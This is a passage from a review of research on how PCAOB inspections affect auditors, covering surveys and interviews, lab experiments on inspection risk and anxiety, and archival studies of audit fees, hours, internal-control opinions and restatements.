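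This fits the fear of enforcement that Johnson, Keune and Winchel found among US auditors. Some of those auditors said they weigh the costs of complying against the benefits. Johnson, Keune and Winchel reason from this that US auditors could start to comply less if the costs keep rising relative to the benefits. That is a prediction from theory, and no interviewee reported complying less.

Most inspectors (57 percent overall and 68 percent in the four countries) agreed that auditors do nothing when they believe the inspector has found a one-off mistake. Many also thought that auditors care more about keeping fees low than about raising quality, which Hanlon and Shroff say probably reflects what clients want. This complaint about low fees and auditors' complaints about wasted hours may well both be about the same tight budget.

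Firms used to dispute inspection findings publicly in their replies to the reports. In a study by Blankley and colleagues (2012), most firms with deficient audits did so. According to Löhlein, they blamed inadequate documentation or said inspectors had misapplied accounting principles, and denied that the audits themselves were deficient. Some of the firms that blamed their documentation were surely right. But that is also the most comfortable excuse, because it admits only a clerical fault, and a firm that believes it will respond by documenting more.

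The largest firms later stopped arguing with the PCAOB in public, and they had reason to. Ege, Knechel and colleagues (2020), in *A Multi-Method Analysis of the PCAOB's Relationship With the Audit Profession*, studied the firms' reply letters from the PCAOB's early years and interviewed eight inspectors and six partners who had been involved. Firms that wrote more negative replies were more likely to have later findings that led a client to restate its accounts, and more likely to have the PCAOB publish its criticisms of their quality control.

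Those associations could arise because firms with worse audits both complained more and failed more. But according to the interviews, the PCAOB also treated public disagreement as a sign that a firm was not complying, took it into account in later inspections and escalated the penalties. Ege and colleagues compare this with responsive regulation, a theory that regulators should try persuasion first and punish only if it fails. By their account, the PCAOB did not start with persuasion, and the firms may have come to resent it. The firms' silence in later reply letters is therefore poor evidence that they agreed with the findings.

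Partners at the large firms criticized the inspectors in private. Houston and Stefaniak (2013) asked experienced partners at annually inspected firms to compare PCAOB inspectors with the firms' own internal reviewers. According to Löhlein, most thought that the PCAOB's inspectors understood the firm's audit methodology less well and that their feedback did less to improve audits. An outsider is unlikely to know a firm's manual better than the firm's own staff, and knowing it is not the inspector's job. Westermann and colleagues similarly describe inspectors as focused on the standards and auditors as focused on their firm's methodology. A team that followed its manual to the letter may be baffled by a finding, even when the manual is at fault.

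### Did the audits improve?

Auditors' opinions of what changed vary with firm size. Daugherty and Tervo (2010), in *PCAOB Inspections of Smaller CPA Firms*, surveyed the leaders of firms with 100 or fewer public clients after their first inspection. The smallest firms generally reported that the inspection had harmed many aspects of their practice, while medium-sized and larger firms were more favourable. Löhlein adds that the larger firms agreed that inspections had improved audit quality overall, but the smaller firms did not.

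Respondents as a whole rated their inspection team's performance favourably and directed their criticism at other parts of the process, which suggests that the smaller firms were not simply hostile to inspectors. Cost may explain some of the difference between smaller and larger firms, because a firm with 80 public clients can spread the expense of writing a new audit manual over far more clients than a firm with two.

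Firms' opinions of inspections also vary with their own inspection results. In a survey by Newman and Oliverio (2010), which Löhlein also covers, most firms without reported deficiencies believed that inspections contributed to audit quality. Firms with deficiencies were much more inclined to question the inspectors' competence and technical knowledge. If a firm's opinion depends on its result, a survey of opinions mostly reflects those results, even if both groups answered sincerely.

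The questions in older surveys on peer review were more useful because they separated compliance from detection. Almost all respondents to McCabe and colleagues' (1993) survey said that peer review helped a firm comply with professional standards, but nearly half doubted that it made the firm more likely to catch a material misstatement. When respondents to newer surveys say that PCAOB inspections improved "audit quality", they could mean either compliance or detection. Auditors who have spent years learning to pass inspections may well think of a compliant audit as a good one.

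Hanlon and Shroff tried to link inspectors' opinions to a measurable quantity, discretionary accruals. These are the part of a company's reported profit that comes from accounting entries rather than cash and that a statistical model does not predict from the company's circumstances. Large discretionary accruals in either direction may mean managers are adjusting the figures, so researchers treat smaller ones as a rough sign of better auditing. Inspections were associated with smaller discretionary accruals, and the association was stronger where inspectors reported more documentation.

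This result is the best evidence in these surveys and interviews that documentation does some good, but it is weak. The link was also stronger where inspectors reported more training, more testing, closer scrutiny of estimates and the removal of weaker partners. Hanlon and Shroff averaged the answers for each regulator, so documentation varies only across about 20 regulators. If the regulators whose auditors document more are also the ones whose auditors test more, that is too few to tell which change mattered. The result does make it less plausible that firms generally cut testing to make room for documentation.

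Audit committee members neither perform nor inspect the audit, so they see it differently. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, interviewed 20 committee members from current US public companies, and 19 said that audit quality in the market as a whole was strong. In a separate exercise, 17 committee members each made 12 choices between pairs of audit teams that differed in factors such as the partner's experience, the firm's inspection record and the accuracy of its past opinions. Past accuracy explained their choices best, though its small lead over good communication could have been due to chance. Both mattered more than the inspection record.

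Doxey and colleagues didn't ask the committee members to compare audits before and after inspections began, so the interviews can't show that the PCAOB is responsible for the quality the members describe. Committee members also can't see errors that nobody has found, and since they supervise the auditor, a low opinion of the audit would reflect badly on them. Still, if the people who appoint auditors care more about accuracy than about inspection results, partners have a commercial reason to keep catching misstatements, however much the firm worries about inspectors.

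### Who answered, and when

Interviews with 20 people can reveal that a practice exists but give only a rough estimate of how common it is. If one in ten auditors skimps on judgment to finish the paperwork, a random sample of 20 has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of including none of them, so a researcher would probably hear of the practice. But if ten of the 20 described it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent.

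Real samples are also not random, because people choose whether to talk. A partner with a grievance about a finding may be more willing to talk to a researcher than one who passed without trouble. If a firm's leaders help pick the participants, they may leave out anyone likely to embarrass the firm. Hanlon and Shroff needed permission from the regulators' senior leaders to survey their inspectors, and about three-quarters of the inspection staff did not take part.

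Both groups have a stake in their answers. Auditors would like lighter inspections, and an auditor with a finding will find it easier to blame paperwork than to admit missing something. Inspectors would like to believe that their work matters, as Hanlon and Shroff acknowledge. Money probably influences the inspectors less, since they reported weak rewards for performance and mostly said they took the job out of interest in auditing and for better work-life balance.

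Answers that go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight. Inspectors who think that auditors tamper with closed files, or put low fees before quality, are admitting that their inspections have limits. Auditors who resent inspections still say that audits improved, but this is weak evidence, because auditors sell audits and are unlikely to tell a researcher that audits got worse. Both groups say that documentation grew. Auditors complain about the growth and inspectors rank it first, so it almost certainly happened.

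Ward, on a Loyola University Chicago blog, describes a study that drew on more than two dozen former inspectors, whose time at the PCAOB spanned 2004 to 2021. They focused on deficiencies they had found themselves and considered legitimate audit failures, so they did not think inspections produced only complaints about paperwork. The study also concluded that the PCAOB trained its inspectors inadequately and published "sanitized" reports.

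Hanlon and Shroff think inspectors have the broader view because they see many firms and audits, while an auditor may be generalising from one or two inspections. This is a fair point about how common a practice is, but it is less persuasive about whether auditors think less carefully than they used to, since inspectors arrive after the audit is over. In *Debate on Public Audit Oversight enforcement*, a short reply to an earlier version of the Australian study, van Buuren and Wong (2016) accept that auditors' and regulators' perceptions have diverged and ask what each group would have to do to bring them back together.

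Most of this testimony is also old. Daugherty and Tervo's respondents were describing their first inspections, Dowling and colleagues finished their interviews in 2013, and Westermann and colleagues finished theirs in 2017. Doxey and colleagues and PCAOB staff have done newer interviews, but with audit committee members rather than auditors. Part I.A findings at the Big Four fell sharply from 2024 to 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) rules out chance because the drop was so large, and suggests that audit practice, inspection methods or the regulator's attitude must have changed. Auditor interviews from 2017 or earlier cannot show which of these changed.

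## Experiments on auditors who expect inspection

Interviews and surveys can't measure how many misstatements auditors miss. In a laboratory, a researcher can choose which accounts contain misstatements and count how often participants approve them. The researcher can also randomly assign participants to expect an inspection or not. In practice, the PCAOB mostly picks risky audits, so comparing inspected with uninspected audits partly compares risky companies with safe ones.

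Experimental tasks are much simpler than real audits, and the participants are sometimes students. Many of the experiments on inspection also cover only planning. They record how many hours auditors say they would spend, but not what the auditors would have caught. Bhaskar's experiment goes further, because participants had to approve or reject accounts and knew the odds of being wrong.

### Two clients and one possible inspection

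In 2016 Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, said that the audits inspectors seldom pick might have fewer deficiencies because they are simpler, or more because firms give them less attention. Bhaskar, who quotes her, tested the idea behind the second possibility by giving each participant one client that inspectors would probably choose and one that they probably wouldn't.

The participants were 105 undergraduates at a large state university, who played a computer game for about an hour and earned $19.55 on average. The game avoided auditing terms by calling the students "verifiers" who checked the value of "assets". The computer played the companies, the investors and the regulator. In each of 20 rounds, every student had a safer client, with a 20 percent chance of misstated accounts, and a riskier client, with a 40 percent chance. Some students faced possible inspections and the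 others did not, which made the design 2 × 2 (inspection by client risk). Bhaskar excluded nine students who misunderstood the penalty for a wrong report, leaving 47 who faced possible inspections and 49 who did not.

Students had two clients. For each, they received 1,000 units of game money and chose an effort level from 1 to 5. The two levels could not add up to more than 6, a limit meant to resemble the busy season. More effort cost more but made the computer's signal less likely to miss a misstatement.

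| Effort | Cost | Chance of missing a misstatement, safer client | Chance of missing a misstatement, riskier client | Penalty if inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 20% | 40% | 150 |
| 2 | 375 | 16% | 28% | 125 |
| 3 | 400 | 8% | 16% | 100 |
| 4 | 450 | 7% | 14% | 75 |
| 5 | 500 | 6% | 12% | 0 |

After seeing the signal, the student approved or rejected the accounts. Rejecting them always cost 500, to represent the trouble of disagreeing with a client. Approving them cost nothing if they were correct. If they were wrong, there was a 50 percent chance that the error would be discovered and cost the student 6,000.

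In the group with inspections, a review board had a 50 percent chance each round of inspecting one of the two clients. It chose the riskier one 95 percent of the time, so the chance of inspection was 47.5 percent for the riskier client and 2.5 percent for the safer one. An inspection cost the student 150 whatever it found, plus the penalty in the table. The penalty depended only on the student's effort, not on whether the report was right. Students knew that the experimenter would read everyone's penalties aloud to the room at the end, starting with the largest.

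Bhaskar chose the numbers so that inspections would never change the most profitable strategy, which was effort 3 on both clients and a report that followed the signal. For example, raising effort from 3 to 5 on the riskier client costs another 100. It saves 0.475 × 100 = 47.5 in expected penalties and 0.4 × 0.04 × 2,500 = 40 by making a missed misstatement less likely. The 2,500 is the expected loss of 3,000 from approving bad accounts, less the 500 it costs to reject them. The total benefit is 87.5, which is less than the cost of the extra effort.

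A student who cared only about money would thus have made the same choices in both groups. In the multitask argument, auditors shift their effort because inspection changes which work is rewarded. Bhaskar removed that motive, so any difference between the groups had to come from something else, such as embarrassment, anxiety or calculation errors.

### Effort goes where inspectors look

Inspections raised the students' average effort on the riskier client from 2.54 to 3.38, an increase of a third, or almost 0.9 standard deviations of their choices. Average effort on the safer client fell from 2.40 to 2.27, which could easily have been chance.

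Without inspections, students put less than the most profitable amount of effort into both clients. The prospect of an inspection raised their effort slightly above that amount on the riskier client but left it below that amount on the safer one. Some of the extra effort was therefore worth making for the students' own earnings alone. Most of it was new effort rather than effort moved from the safer client, since students in both groups left part of their allowance of 6 unused on average.

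Experienced auditors respond similarly, but they seem readier to take time from other work. In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* (2024), Detzen, Gold and Wright asked 182 of them to plan the hours for each account in an audit. Some read that inspectors were likely to look at a particular account and others that this was unlikely, but the account's risk of misstatement was the same in both cases. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the study, auditors who thought inspection of trade receivables (money that customers owe the company) was likely planned about seven more hours for that account. They planned fewer hours for other accounts, even those with a high risk of misstatement.

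Under auditing standards, auditors should spend their hours where misstatements are likely. Detzen, Gold and Wright separated the risk of misstatement from the risk of inspection, which field researchers can seldom do, and found that auditors shifted their hours toward the account that interested inspectors. An auditor might have taken the inspectors' interest as a hint that the receivables were riskier than the case described. That could justify the seven extra hours spent on receivables, but it's a poor reason to cut the time for an account that the case described as risky.

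The experiment measured only planned effort, so it can't show whether auditors would spend the seven hours writing to more customers to confirm what they owe or writing a longer memo. It also can't show how many misstatements the auditors would have missed in the accounts that lost hours.

Earlier experiments had similar results. Bhaskar reports that Stefaniak, Houston and Brandon (2017), in *Investigating inspection risk*, and Winn (2019), in a working paper on partner rotation, both found that auditors planned more effort for clients with a higher inspection risk. Stefaniak and colleagues include harm to both the firm and the individual auditor in that risk. These experiments also measured planned effort, and more effort for one client does not in itself harm anyone. Bhaskar included a second client, which showed what happened to the work that inspectors were unlikely to read.

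Real audit teams also seem to respond to the prospect of a review. In their study of firms' internal inspections, Aobdia and Petacchi found that teams returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating and increased effort on later audits of the same client after a bad one. If the client had needed the extra work, one would expect a team with a good rating to keep doing some of it.

The American Accounting Association's summary suggests that regulators might choose more inspections at random, so that auditors have less reason to guess whether they will be inspected. The PCAOB already chooses some that way. Bhaskar also thinks randomness might help, but warns that auditors who think an inspection is likely and can't prepare for it may become more anxious and make worse decisions.

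### Worse decisions on the safer client

Bhaskar counted a decision as low-quality when a student approved the accounts after the signal had warned of a misstatement. The warning was right 90 percent of the time, so approving the accounts carried an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 × 6,000 = 2,700, against 500 for rejecting them. A student who approved them resembles an auditor who has good evidence that goodwill is overstated and signs the opinion anyway. The odds were the same for both clients, both groups and every level of effort, so the measure separates judgment from effort.

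On the safer client, students approved accounts against the warning 7.3 percent of the time without inspections and 15.1 percent of the time with them. Students who faced inspections did so less often on the riskier client, though Bhaskar's article gives that rate as 9.1 percent in one place and 7.3 percent in another.

The doubling rests on very few decisions, because accounts that are usually right seldom set off a warning. Before Bhaskar's statistical adjustments, the percentages work out to 16 bad decisions after 113 warnings with inspections and 11 after 125 without. The p-value was 0.064 on a one-tailed test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.13, which most researchers would not consider statistically significant.

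An earlier version with 44 participants showed a much larger difference on the safer client, from 2.4 percent without inspections to 19.3 percent with them. This makes chance a less likely explanation. But warnings in that version were never wrong, so anyone who ignored one knowingly approved false accounts. Ignoring a warning could therefore have been a gamble on not getting caught rather than a lapse of judgment.

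Across both clients, the inspected students made fewer bad decisions than the other group (49 after 664 warnings, compared with 66 after 661). The difference came from the riskier client, which set off most of the warnings, but it was not statistically significant for that client alone.

Average effort, the chances in the table and the rate at which students ignored warnings together give a rough estimate of how many misstatements got through. Over 100 rounds, missed misstatements fall from about 12 to 8 on the riskier client and rise from about 4 to 5 on the safer one. These figures depend on how common Bhaskar made misstatements in the game, but they imply that inspections helped investors overall and may have slightly hurt those in the safer company. Bhaskar thinks real inspections could have a similar effect, improving the average audit but worsening audits of the clients that inspectors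 rarely choose.

### Nerves as an explanation

Bhaskar uses attentional control theory, a psychological account of anxiety, to explain why the threat of an inspection on one client would harm decisions about another. According to the theory, anxious people attend more to whatever threatens them and have less attention left for everything else. A student worried about the riskier client might work hard on it and then make a hasty decision about the safer one. Closer attention to the riskier client might make up for the harm that anxiety does to decisions about it.

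After the last round, students rated how much pressure they had felt over each client, how important it was to get the decisions right, and how nervous they had felt during the game, from 1 (relaxed) to 5 (nervous). In Bhaskar's statistical model, inspections increased the pressure students felt over the riskier client, students under more pressure were more anxious, and anxious students made more bad decisions. Each link was statistically significant in the predicted direction.

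Students also described their strategies in their own words. For the safer client, anxious students in the inspected group were more likely to describe a strategy other than following the signal. This pattern did not appear for the riskier client or in the group without inspections. Deliberate cheating explains the results less well, because penalties depended only on effort and the prospect of inspection gave students no new reason to file a false report.

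The evidence for anxiety's part in the chain is weaker than it looks. Average anxiety was 2.62 with inspections and 2.40 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But anxiety was higher under inspection in a separate experiment in Bhaskar's dissertation, *Effects of risk-based inspections on auditor behavior* (2014, under the name Shefchik).

The links are also small. Their standardised coefficients are 0.292, 0.265 and 0.142, which multiply to give an effect through anxiety of about 0.011. The remaining direct effect of inspections on bad decisions about the safer client is 0.116, about ten times as large. This direct effect was no longer statistically significant, so Bhaskar concludes that anxiety accounts for the whole effect. But an estimate can miss significance because the sample is small, and one this large leaves plenty of room for other explanations.

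The experiment did not randomly assign anxiety either. Students reported their anxiety at the end, when those who had lost 6,000 on a bad decision might well have felt nervous because of that decision. The result held when Bhaskar controlled for students' earnings, which weakens this objection but does not eliminate it.

If anxiety harms judgment only when people are short of time, more staff might solve the problem. Bhaskar repeated the 44-person version with 42 new participants and raised the limit on total effort from 6 to 7. Inspections no longer raised effort more for the riskier client than for the safer one, and they no longer worsened decisions about the safer one. The small sample doesn't fully explain this, because a similar number of people had been enough to show both effects under the tighter limit. But students in the main experiment had on average left some of their 6 units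 unused, so it is odd that one more unit would matter so much.

The game also had no paperwork. The review board saw effort directly, and every unit of effort improved the chance of finding a misstatement, so students couldn't protect themselves with a long memo. Bhaskar's results therefore concern a different harm from inspection, the neglect of work that inspectors are unlikely to see. Real audits might suffer from both this neglect and defensive documentation. The neglect could be milder in practice, since auditors find inspections harder to predict than the students did. It could also be more severe, since an inspection finding can hurt a partner's career and the students' fines were small.

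### More hours without more caution

Stefaniak's 2009 dissertation, *Investigating the effects of post-audit review salience on auditor judgments*, came closer to everyday audit planning. Stefaniak divided 48 auditors into three groups. One group's materials drew attention to a PCAOB inspection, another's drew attention to the firm's own internal review, and the third's mentioned no review. The auditors then made planning and reporting decisions, so the experiment measured both effort and judgment.

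Auditors who had a review in mind budgeted more hours, planned more testing of the client's figures and set higher fees. Stefaniak had also predicted that they would make more conservative judgments (less favourable to the client), but they did not. On its face, this result fits critics' claim that inspection leads auditors to do more work and charge more while reaching the same conclusion.

Two things make that reading less secure. With equal groups, each had only 16 auditors, and a comparison between groups of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation. The study could easily have missed a modest shift towards caution. Also, a conservative judgment isn't always correct.

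The auditors who had a review in mind also thought the client was riskier, in worse financial condition and more likely to involve them in a lawsuit. They may therefore have added hours because they sincerely believed the client needed them. If so, interviews will miss some of the influence of inspections, because an auditor who thinks a client is risky will give that as the reason for the extra work.

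The higher fees suggest that auditors expect clients to pay for some of the extra hours. Bhaskar reports that partners in Houston and Stefaniak's later survey were less hopeful and said they could not raise fees enough to recover the full cost of the work that inspections had added. An auditor in an experiment can set a fee without persuading a client to accept it.

### When the record changes the verdict

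In *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality*, McNellis, Sweeney and Dalton (2021) studied how much an auditor gains by documenting work, from the perspective of people who might judge the auditor in court. They asked law students, as stand-ins for legal professionals, about a failed audit. In a 3 × 2 design, they varied whether the auditor had investigated evidence that conflicted with the audit's conclusion, whether the auditor had documented the investigation, and whether the rules required that documentation.

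When the rules required no record, the students gave the auditor credit for investigating, and documenting the investigation made no significant difference. Under rules that required a record, as the PCAOB's 2004 documentation standard does, they gave credit only if the auditor had documented the investigation.

The documentation requirement itself seems to have changed the students' idea of a good audit. They credited undocumented work when no rule required a record, so they evidently believed then that the auditor had done it. Doubt about whether the work took place therefore doesn't seem to explain why they withheld credit when a rule did require a record. The specialist in the goodwill example, who tested the growth rate but left no record, could get no more credit from a court than from an inspector.

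McNellis and colleagues write that one of the PCAOB's main aims in the 2004 standard was to reduce auditors' exposure to lawsuits by raising the standard of care for documentation. Their results suggest that the rule protects auditors who document their work but leaves those who don't worse off than they would have been without it. The rule also gives auditors a reason to document their work that is unrelated to inspection, so some of the documentation they blame on the PCAOB may be meant as a defence against lawsuits. The experiment measured how law students judge the record rather than what auditors do, and practising lawyers or jurors might judge it differently.

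The form of a record can also affect the auditor's own judgment. *Mitigating workpaper default effects that impair auditors risk assessment accuracy* describes an experiment that measured judgment quality directly, through the accuracy of risk assessments. Audit staff assessed risks less accurately if their workpapers came with answers already filled in, apparently because people tend to leave a default answer alone.

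The researchers also tested a remedy that eliminated the harm caused by the filled-in answers and made staff who started from blank workpapers more accurate about risks that had not changed. The experiment did not involve inspection, but it is relevant to the firms that responded to inspectors with more standard forms. If a goodwill form comes with "4% appears reasonable" already on it, a junior auditor may be less likely to notice when 4% is no longer reasonable.

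## Fees, hours and audit quality in archival studies

Archival studies use records of real audits, such as the fees companies disclose, the opinions auditors sign and the restatements that sometimes follow. A few researchers have also used the PCAOB's private data on hours worked. The auditors in these records had clients and careers at stake. Each study needs to show whether effort or fees rose after an inspection and whether the audits improved.

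### What a higher fee can mean

Suppose an audit takes 10,000 hours at an average of $200 an hour, so the client pays $2.0 million. After an inspection finding, the fee rises to $2.16 million. The team may have spent 800 more hours on testing, or 800 more hours documenting tests it had always done. It may also have worked the same 10,000 hours and charged an average of $216 an hour.

A change in who does the work could have the same effect. If partners work 1,000 of the hours at $560 and everyone else works 9,000 at $160, the total is again $2.0 million. Moving 400 hours from staff to partners adds 400 × $400 = $160,000, although total hours stay the same.

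The hourly rate can rise because wages do, or because the auditor wants a premium for expected penalties. In a preliminary working paper, *PCAOB Inspections and Audit Fees*, Offermanns (2011) argues that a premium is unlikely to explain much. Competition among smaller firms holds down profit margins, clients resist paying more for the same audit, and a premium would not satisfy inspectors who have already found a fault. These are fair arguments against the $216 rate, but they do little to distinguish testing from writing, because both take hours and either might satisfy an inspector.

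An unchanged fee is ambiguous too. If the client refuses to pay more, the team may work 10,800 hours for $2.0 million, or about $185 an hour, and the public data will show no change.

### After a finding, and after a clean inspection

Data on hours show whether a change in fees reflects a change in the amount of work or in the hourly rate. Aobdia's *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* uses the PCAOB's confidential records of individual inspections from 2003 to 2013 and, for the eight largest firms, the hours worked by each level of staff from 2008 to 2013. Aobdia was a research fellow at the PCAOB at the time. According to *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), published by his business school in Kellogg Insight, the PCAOB checked his reports for confidential details but could not stop him from releasing results it disliked.

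In the year after a Part I finding, firms spent 9 percent more hours on the same client, compared with audits the PCAOB had not inspected. Partners' hours rose by 20 percent. Two years after the finding, these clients had fewer restatements, which suggests that auditors were catching more errors before clients published their figures.

Some firms had dismissed the findings as minor documentation issues or differences of judgment. Aobdia replies that they were "more than just documentation", because partners, not only junior staff, put in much more time. But partners' time accounts for only part of the increase. In the invented audit, the 9 percent increase is 900 hours. If partners had worked 500 of the original 10,000 hours, their 20 percent increase would be 100 hours, and the rest of the team would have worked the other 800. A partner who fears a second finding might also spend those 100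 hours making sure the file is complete. The fall in restatements is better evidence that the changes went beyond documentation, because a tidier file does not by itself correct a company's figures.

Some of that fall might have happened anyway. Inspectors tend to find faults in audits that went unusually badly, and the next audit of the same client will probably go better even if nobody changes anything. But this can't so easily explain why hours also rose on uninspected audits by the same partner or office after a finding. Firms were evidently reacting to the finding, although hours alone don't show that the uninspected audits improved.

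Audit quality improved most when the firm had also received a Part II finding about its quality control. Aobdia suggests this is because correcting a firm-wide problem improves the work on every audit. A partner who fixes only what an inspector criticised in one file may achieve less.

By contrast, among the 72 percent of inspected audits that passed, quality fell the next year and hours fell two years after the inspection. Passing makes another inspection of the same client less likely in the following year, so the team has less to fear. The firm may also conclude that it did more work than necessary. Aobdia writes that, in several instances, firms and clients "gravitate toward the level set by the Part I Finding bar".

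Audit quality fell a year before hours did, so the drop in quality does not show that the lost hours had been useful rather than spent on paperwork for inspectors. Auditors may have become less careful before they started working less. The audits that passed inspection may also have gone unusually well, in which case the next ones were closer to normal.

Auditors who specialised in the client's industry did not cut their hours or audit quality after passing a PCAOB inspection. Aobdia attributes this to their clients, who hire specialists for better audits and expect to keep getting them.

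The PCAOB inspected about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms. With a 72 percent pass rate, 36 of those would pass and 14 would receive findings, so more audits would slip than improve. But each finding also leads to more work on other audits. Aobdia believes the net effect is positive and, like Bhaskar, thinks less predictable inspections might help.

### More adverse opinions on internal control

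The best evidence that inspections produced more than paperwork comes from audits of internal control, meaning a company's own checks on its figures. At the packaging company, one check might be a yearly review of the growth rate by someone who did not build the model. A material weakness is a gap in these checks that could let a material misstatement through. An auditor who finds one must give an adverse opinion on the controls. These opinions are public, so researchers can count them.

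DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, show that adverse opinions on internal controls had become rare. Big Four firms gave them to 10.0 percent of clients in 2005 and 1.9 percent in 2010. The rate also fell from 19.9 to 3.8 percent among companies that later restated that year's accounts. Those companies' controls had plainly failed, so improved controls might not explain the whole decline. The Securities and Exchange Commission suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses.

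In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. The share of inspected Big Four audits with a deficiency in this area rose from 3.8 percent in 2010 to 32.7 percent in 2013.

DeFond and Lennox examined 13,933 control opinions from 102 firms over those four years. They compared each firm with itself across years, controlling for changes that affected all firms in a given year. Grant Thornton's deficiency rate for control audits rose from 2.6 to 48.4 percent over the period, while McGladrey's rose only from 5.6 to 9.3 percent. If criticism from inspectors leads a firm to find more weaknesses, adverse opinions should increase more at firms whose deficiency rates rose sharply, such as Grant Thornton.

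The predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.00 to 5.21 percent when the deficiency rate in a firm's latest inspection report rose from 2.7 percent (the 10th percentile) to 38.5 percent (the 90th). Deficiencies unrelated to internal control made no significant difference, so a bad report did not make auditors harsher in general.

Those estimates come from a working paper. The article that DeFond and Lennox published in 2017 has the same main results.

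Better record-keeping alone could hardly explain the change in audit opinions. DeFond and Lennox argue that if a team had tested the controls properly and merely failed to document the tests, documenting them should not change its opinion. Having to write about a control could lead a team to notice a weakness, but in that case the writing would have improved the audit.

DeFond and Lennox tested whether auditors were giving more adverse opinions just to be safe. They used companies whose accounts for the same year later proved to be misstated, since these companies deserved an adverse opinion. If auditors had only become more cautious, a growing share of adverse opinions would have gone to companies with sound accounts, and the link between misstatements and adverse opinions would have weakened.

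It did not weaken significantly. Over the same range of deficiency rates, the coefficients imply that the odds of an adverse opinion rose by a factor of about 2.7 for companies with a known misstatement, which deserved one, and about 3.2 for the others.

This is evidence against the idea that auditors issued adverse opinions indiscriminately, but it is not conclusive. A firm that became equally stricter with every client, on the same evidence as before, would also multiply the odds by a similar factor in both groups, and the estimated difference between the groups is imprecise. About three-quarters of the companies with adverse opinions had no known misstatement, although a company can have a material weakness for years before it causes an error.

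Auditors had little reason, however, to give adverse opinions merely out of caution. In the inspection reports DeFond and Lennox studied, inspectors criticised inadequate testing of controls (in 17 percent of inspected audits) and inadequate evaluation of the weaknesses auditors had found (in 2 percent), but they never criticised a firm for failing to give an adverse opinion. Firms that gave more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get better results from it, and they risked losing the clients who received those opinions.

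Fees rose by about 3 percent over the same range of deficiency rates. On the hypothetical $2.0 million audit, that is roughly $65,000, or 325 hours at $200 an hour. DeFond and Lennox attribute the rise to more rigorous work, which is plausible because the opinions also changed. However, the team could still have spent much of the 325 hours on documentation.

Audit work may also have grown more than fees did. DeFond and Lennox note that when Johnson, Keune and Winchel asked 18 auditors about the cost of fixing deficiencies, 12 said it was hard to pass on to clients. At firms that the PCAOB inspects only every three years, adverse opinions rose significantly but fees did not.

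Even after the improvement, auditors missed most of the companies that deserved adverse opinions. In 2013, Big Four firms gave clean control opinions to 91 percent of the clients that later restated that year's accounts. DeFond and Lennox caution that they can't say whether the benefits justified the higher fees and the cost of inspections.

Eight firms issued 94 percent of the opinions in the sample but received only 32 inspection reports in total, a narrow base for a conclusion about thousands of audits. The result is more convincing because it also appears separately among the 94 smaller firms, which were inspected on a different schedule.

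Researchers can seldom repeat this test in other areas of auditing, because it requires auditors to publish an opinion on the same subject that inspectors criticise. Auditors do publish going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive, but inspectors rarely criticise them. Of the 2,226 audits that inspectors examined from 2010 to 2013, 764 had deficiencies, and only five of those concerned going-concern judgments. DeFond and Lennox found no significant effect in this area. Auditors publish no separate opinion on goodwill, so the same method can't show whether they now question growth rates harder.

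Earlier studies had generally found little evidence that inspections improved US audits, according to the published version of *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017). The effect is hard to measure in the US because the PCAOB inspects every firm with public clients, leaving no uninspected firms for comparison. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) instead compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Audit quality did not differ noticeably between the two groups before inspections began, but afterwards it was higher among auditors open to inspection, even in countries that had their own audit regulator.

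### Fees that fall and hours that do not help

An inspector can fault an audit in two ways. In the goodwill audit, the team might break auditing standards by failing to test the growth rate. It might also fail to notice that the company broke accounting rules by leaving the factory out of the book value.

In *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and audit fees*, Alam, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied 98,393 yearly observations of audit clients from 2004 to 2021. They found that fees rose in the years after auditing deficiencies and fell in the years after accounting deficiencies. The large, annually inspected firms accounted for most of the effect.

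The researchers think that firms charge more after an auditing deficiency to recover the cost of fixing it, but accept a lower fee after an accounting deficiency because the fault is more serious and they want to keep the client. A lower fee therefore doesn't necessarily mean less effort. Auditors who have missed a real accounting error probably work at least as hard afterward but have less bargaining power. The firm in the invented example might put in 10,800 hours and still agree to a fee of $1.9 million.

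Other studies also suggest that fees do not always reflect a change in effort. Alam and colleagues point out that Aobdia found an increase in audit hours after an inspection finding but no corresponding rise in fees, so the firms probably earned less from those audits. A researcher who saw only the fees could have concluded that auditors ignored the findings. Alam and colleagues also cite Acito and colleagues, who found that Big Four fees did not change in response to inspection reports.

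Hours measure effort better than fees do, but more effort does not always mean a better audit. In *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies*, Aobdia also used PCAOB data, comparing the largest firms by the number of faults inspectors had found in their quality control. Firms with more faults worked more hours for the same fees, and their audits were worse.

This could happen at a firm whose manual makes every team fill in forms that don't help it find errors. It could also happen if badly trained staff take longer to do the same tests, or if poor supervision leaves managers redoing work late in the audit. Only the first explanation involves needless paperwork, and the hours don't show which is right.

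### Small firms that charged more

Blankley, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *A note on the effect of PCAOB inspections on the audit quality*, studied small firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years. After their first inspection, firms with deficiencies raised their fees significantly more than firms without any, but they did not correct the staffing problems associated with those deficiencies.

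Blankley and colleagues regard the higher fees as consistent with greater effort. A firm can do more work without hiring, but then its existing staff have to work longer or take time from other clients.

Tired or stretched auditors probably miss more, so staffing matters. In *Audit deficiency and auditor workload*, Chang, Luo and Zhou (2017) also studied triennially inspected firms and found that deficient audits were more likely at those with heavier workloads. Auditors at these firms were also more likely to miss departures from accounting rules, or to have deficiencies that led the client to make a significant adjustment or a restatement. Adding paperwork without adding people could make this problem worse.

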